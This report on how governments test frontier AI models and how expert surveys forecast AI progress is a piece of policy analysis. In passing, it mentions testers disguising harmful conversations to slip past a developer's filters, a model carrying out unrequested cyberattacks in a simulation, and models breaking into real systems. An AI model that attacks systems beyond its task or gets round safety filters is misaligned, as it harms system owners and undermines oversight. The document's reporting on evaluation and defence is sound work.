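AISI also wants developers to promise not to log its tests, since a developer that kept the questions might train on them, even by accident. It sends its findings to the developer before release, and the developer decides what to do about them. AISI doesn't certify models as safe, because it thought the science was too young to support such a promise.

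### How one finding reached British companies

AISI's result on the Zero Energy network in December 2026 is a good example of what can happen to a finding next. The NCSC, which had reviewed the network's design, was well placed to interpret the result. AISI published a technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and the NCSC published a companion post that turned the result into advice. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it told organisations to:

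- take services off the internet if they don't need to be there
- know which systems are connected and who owns them
- fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days
- watch continuously for intrusions and respond quickly
- be able to isolate a compromised system while keeping critical services running
- take old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them
- use passkeys, protect administrators' accounts and keep tested backups.

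Engadget also reports that the NCSC told organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. This part of the advice depends most on AISI's finding. Peter Haigh of the NCSC conceded that the rest was not new, only more urgent. The two bodies had previously worked together on AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which explains how defenders can use AI to strengthen systems and detect attacks.

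The NCSC now wants serious flaws fixed within hours, which is hard even for the government. In October, ANI's *Build machines that serve us* reported that the British government's vulnerability-monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

Organisations may not have long to catch up. The AI Security Institute found that two recent models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap holds, a downloadable model could match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, one to five months after the NCSC's warning, and anyone running it could try to remove its safeguards.

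AISI also reports directly to the prime minister. It wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November, and he quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports AISI's view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI thought capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but said it was "highly uncertain" about this.

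Burnham published the letter and announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also commits AISI to publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The letter was probably only one influence on these decisions. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of two AI developers that weekend, and Britain's work and pensions ministry had just suffered a cyberattack that he thought AI had assisted.

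### When another government can stop the tests

Voluntary access depends on the developer's government as well as the developer. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model".

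The effect on AISI was probably smaller than the headlines suggested. Anthropic had not given AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, but no other organisation outside the United States had received it either, and AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

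On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that Britain had kept its access and that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of the American policy. AISI then used this access to test GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before its November release. Narayan was cautious about whether the access would last. He told Bloomberg that a country depending on technology from elsewhere has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will hold.

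### The American centre

President Biden's administration set up what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The centre signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities and completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

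Developers often give the centre models with reduced safeguards or none. The centre can also bring in specialists from other agencies and work in classified settings. This is a big advantage in weapons-related tests of models, because an evaluator who knows which details are secret can better judge whether a model's answer would really help someone.

The centre's position has since weakened. The Associated Press reports that in April 2026 its director lost the job within days of being hired, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also acting director. By August the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. Other organisations still publish some of its work, such as the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released in October.

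Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, so the extent of the arrangement is unclear. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. With no permanent head and no public reports, the centre would find it hard to prove that nobody had altered its findings.

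### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which sets up a separate, classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. Developers take part voluntarily. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that national security agencies design the tests and set a secret threshold. Any model that reaches that threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order doesn't publicly define.

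The government then asks the developer for access to the model for up to 30 days. After that, the developer can give early access to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Thirty days is about as long as the European code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. The agencies finalised their testing framework in August, but CBS News reported in September that they had not published it.

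The Federation's main criticism is that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert could catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors. The government funds these centres, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

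The proposal would take some time, but it seems worthwhile. An outside laboratory could tell the NSA that a test is broken. The laboratory would be less useful against political pressure, because it would depend on the Defense Department for much of its work.

### What the European Commission can demand

Narayan (2026) announced AISI's continued access in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* and compared the present to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. Earlier laws to protect working children had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison overstates AISI's power, since those inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's permission. The European Commission is much closer than AISI to having that power over AI.

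The European Commission created its AI Office in 2024 to carry out the AI Act. The office planned for more than 140 staff, but these include lawyers and economists, and some work on promoting European AI. The office also hires outside testers, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on the risks of general-purpose models.

Developers' duties under the act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now take these steps:

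1. **Demand information.** A binding request must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the developer must provide and by when. It must also warn of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.
2. **Evaluate the model.** The Commission can do this if the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU. It can demand technical access, including source code, and appoint outside experts. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a risk.
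3. **Require changes.** It can tell a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.
4. **Impose a fine.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The maximum EU fine for a company with a turnover of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion. California can seek at most $1 million per violation, so a large developer has much more reason to answer truthfully when EU regulators ask a question.

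These powers have limits. Models released in Europe before August 2025 do not have to comply until August 2027. The Commission's authority mostly concerns models on the European market, and Kwon and Casper found that it gives officials no independent way to discover which models a company uses only internally. Access to source code is also of little use without people who can interpret it, and the Commission competes with the companies it regulates to hire them.

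AISI often sees a model before the Commission does, because developers give it access before release and the European model report is not due until the model goes on sale. But a developer can refuse AISI's next request. After four months of enforcement, it is too early to judge whether the Commission's legal powers will give it better knowledge than AISI gets through good relations with developers.

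### The international network and China's filing system

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Members compare methods and have run joint tests, for example on how agents behave in different languages. This should help smaller institutes that can't afford a full testing programme. But the network can't require developers to provide models or members to share results with each other. Britain and the United States were both founding members, but this did not prevent their dispute over access in September.

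China has the strictest check before release. A company must pass a security assessment and file details with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for acceptable answers to at least 90% of those sampled.

Chinese officials can keep a chatbot off the market until they are satisfied with it, which neither AISI nor CAISI can do. But the test mainly concerns the chatbot's answers, including those on politically sensitive subjects. Officials learn much less from it about whether the model could break into a network. The filing requirement also does not cover models that a company uses only for its own research.

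### What government tests have changed

The institutes' testing has had its clearest documented effects on safeguards. In 2025 the American centre tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. It found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other sites. OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes.

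Government testers found a way to disguise harmful conversations so that they got past Anthropic's filters. The company reported that it redesigned the filters to deal with that whole class of attack.

These cases come from the developers, who benefit from appearing responsive, but they are specific and believable. A broader claim is harder to check. IT之家's *英国将加强网络防御，AI 国务大臣呼吁人工智能企业加大安全保障力度* cites information given to the British Parliament in April 2026 that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that its findings had led to changes before release, but it doesn't specify how many models changed, or how.

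Evidence that a government test stopped or delayed a release is much weaker. OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra 25 days before AISI published its finding that the model carried out unrequested attacks in a simulation. AISI's work may have influenced the safeguards on the public version, but no published account shows that it affected the release date. Earlier in 2026, the American government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, which shows that a government can control who gets a model, but Business Standard's account doesn't connect that decision with a test.

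Effects on rules are also hard to trace. In October the British government announced changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, they cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and proper reviews of serious AI incidents. The plans followed a summer in which several developers' models broke into real systems and AISI had an incident of its own. Those events probably did more than any planned test to persuade ministers, although AISI's expertise may have helped them decide what to do.

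### How much can stay secret

Governments have good reasons to keep some test results secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker repeat the attack, and published test questions soon stop being useful. Developers may also refuse to hand over an unreleased model if they expect its details to leak.

But secrecy also hides the testers' mistakes. Because AISI disclosed the router error in its Zero Energy test, readers could discount the result accordingly. If the NSA's classified tests contained a similar fault, the government might put the wrong models on its list of covered models, and almost nobody outside the agencies could find out.

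The Associated Press contrasts this with American car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the data and use it to set national standards. The comparison is imperfect, because crash results don't teach anyone how to cause a crash. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that officials should publicly explain decisions that affect the public so much.

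Without helping attackers, a government could publish how many models it tested, how long it had with each, whether safeguards were on, how many developers made changes as a result, and which outside body checked its methods. AISI already publishes much of this for individual tests, but not a full count of the changes its private findings have led to. Members of Congress or Parliament with security clearance could examine what a government can't safely publish.

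## Surveys of experts and officials

Officials who can't test a model or read a secret test report often ask experts what to expect. A survey can measure what experts believe and how much they disagree. If the experts predict something specific, researchers can later check how accurate they were. Surveys don't measure the AI system itself, though, because even if most researchers think a model can break into a network, they may be wrong.

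### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has surveyed the same panel about AI roughly once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies, and researchers at AI policy organisations. The panel also includes members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics.

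The institute listed about 4,000 suitable experts, and 280 of them, or 7%, completed at least one survey. Others joined on a colleague's recommendation. People who agree to make monthly forecasts may think differently from those who don't, so Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to groups under-represented by age, continent, employer and several other traits. This barely changed the results, but weighting can't correct for differences of opinion between participants and non-participants who share those traits.

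Each question comes with background information and a rule for deciding the answer. For most quantities, panellists give a median, which they think the result is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and a range around it. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey. The institute also pays more for accurate forecasts, using scoring rules that reward honesty. For a yes-or-no question, a common rule of this kind is the Brier score:

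penalty = (p − x)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a panellist believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. Reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 100% would raise it to 0.30, and hedging at 50% would raise it to 0.25.

Experts' forecasts can differ widely from the median. A quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to earn most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

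The wording of a question can also change what an answer means. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected 23% of panellists to call it rapid, would also have answered 23%. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

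*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the panel's spring 2026 forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could outperform a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expected year was 2050. Headlines tend to use 2050, but that date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. When that chance is included, the odds reach 50% in roughly 2057.

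### Forecasts and results

Several of the institute's forecasts can already be compared with results. Some come from the AI panel and others from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity and related trends.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026 | 14% | Not reported | 33% on one problem set |
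| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| Chance given to AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | It happened in July 2025 |
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from air, 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

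Panellists made the programming forecast in November and December 2025, when the median expert expected a score of 33% at the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. A reader commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The 95% confidence interval for five out of 15 runs from about 12% to 62%. The institute will count the result as at least 33%, so the forecast was too low by the institute's rule, but the size of the error is uncertain.

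The experts expected the record time horizon (the length of task a model completes at a given success rate) to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies they assumed it would double about every seven months, which matches METR's original trend. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so more than four-fifths of the expected increase had occurred within three weeks of the survey opening.

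Longer-range forecasts seem less accurate. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the three easier tiers of the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in the 2022 tournament, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred on four AI questions, while superforecasters gave 9.7%. The same forecasters were far too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not cautious about all technology.

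### Are experts generally too cautious?

The resolved questions are good evidence that many experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. They don't settle whether experts are too cautious about AI in general, partly because forecasts that are too low can be proven wrong sooner than forecasts that are too high. If experts predict a record of 14% by the end of the year, a model could exceed that in January, but a shortfall can't be confirmed until the end of December. Early results will therefore make forecasters look more cautious than they are.

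The AI questions also aren't independent of one another. A better training method could raise scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge at the same time, so wrong forecasts on four benchmarks may reflect a single mistake. By a standard formula, it would take about 180 independent questions to reliably tell whether events that a forecaster rates at 60% happen 60% or 70% of the time. When the institute assessed its tournament, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and only some of those were about AI.

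Other forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a separate survey, whose median forecasts for 2025 were about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, fairly close on two other benchmarks, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Epoch suspects that some people guessed too low on Cybench because they didn't extend the existing trend. The tournament also suggests that extending trends is useful, since individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that continued recent ones. A government that pays for expert forecasts of benchmark scores should at least compare them with a trend line.

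Inferring effects on society from benchmarks would be a mistake, because experts could underestimate what models can do and still overestimate how quickly hospitals or factories will use them, as experts did with carbon capture. In 2025 the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. Panellists saw a starting figure of 2%, which a later version of the underlying study put at about 4%. Some might have given a higher forecast had they seen the newer figure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this problem, called anchoring, among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with question wording and the choice of respondents.

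Accuracy on short-term questions also hasn't shown whose forecasts of catastrophe to trust. In the tournament, the most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about long-term risks than the least accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that its panel considers a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. It may be decades before anyone can check that forecast.

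Some forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* can never be fully checked. The median expert predicts 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. The difference between the two figures reflects the effect that experts expect faster AI progress to have on public health. At most one of the two conditions will be met, so no later event can show that the difference was right.

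The panel is more useful for tracking changes of mind because the same people answer more than once. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share of returning experts who thought AI would most likely matter about as much as electricity by 2040 rose from 38% to 53%. In a survey with new respondents each time, a difference in who answered could have produced that shift.

### AI Impacts' surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The surveys go to people who have published in leading AI conferences or journals.

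For the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at one of six such venues in 2023. About 10% replied, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at these venues. Their views sometimes differ from those of other researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 interviews from August and September 2025, found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than researchers at frontier companies. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most advanced research systems for internal use.

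AI Impacts asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. But when the 2024 survey asked when every occupation could be automated, the combined answer was 2098. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

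Answers about extreme risk were less sensitive to wording. In 2024 the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023, three versions of the question produced a median of 5% and a fourth produced 10%, so the worry probably did not come from one badly worded question. The 10% is still a judgment, because researchers have no past cases from which to calculate the risk.

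The 2023 survey also asked whether users of leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only 20% of respondents thought this more likely than not, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They answered before Anthropic's work on the Jacobian lens and AISI's warning that models are becoming harder to monitor, so researchers today might be either more hopeful or less.

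AI Impacts collected the latest of these answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026. Over that period, the time horizon of leading models would have grown eightfold if it doubled every seven months, or about 38-fold if it doubled every four. The 2042 date therefore reflects what researchers thought before they had seen any of the models released in 2025 or 2026. The delay matters because the field changes quickly, and the answer had already moved by five years between the previous two rounds.

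### What officials understand

There is no established measure of how well legislators and regulators understand frontier AI, and surveys of experts don't supply one because they include few officials. The Forecasting Research Institute recruits its policy experts from researchers at organisations that lead the policy debate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who answered anonymously, saw the group's answers and could then revise their own. Of the 227 whose employer it lists, 12 worked in government, nine at a frontier AI company and 102 at a university. Nearly all 272 had worked on AI risk for at least two years, so even the 12 in government are a poor guide to what an ordinary member of parliament knows.

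Audit offices have better figures on staff shortages. When Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023, about 70% described a lack of skills as a barrier to adopting AI. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee still cited that result in March 2025, and added that half the posts advertised in the civil service's 2024 digital and data recruitment campaigns had gone unfilled. These figures show that departments struggled to hire people who could help them use AI, but they provide little evidence about whether a regulator could find the weak point in a developer's system card, which takes different knowledge.

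Officials' understanding is also likely to vary widely. AISI's technical staff test frontier models themselves, and some of its people helped run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A national average would not show the difference between these staff and a legislator who votes on an AI bill after one briefing.

Asking officials how well they understand AI would measure their confidence rather than their knowledge. Programmers in METR's study thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, even though they were judging their own work in a field they knew well. A better survey would give a random sample of officials questions with known answers and ask how sure they were of each one. It could ask whether "cannot rule out" means a model has reached a capability threshold, or whether California's law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Officials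 who were 90% sure on average but right only half the time would need different training from officials who knew they were guessing.

The survey should also ask where officials get their information. An official briefed only by AI companies could answer most questions correctly and still not know what the companies had left out. To detect such gaps, the survey would have to ask about facts that developers have little reason to volunteer, such as how many days outside evaluators had with a model before its release.
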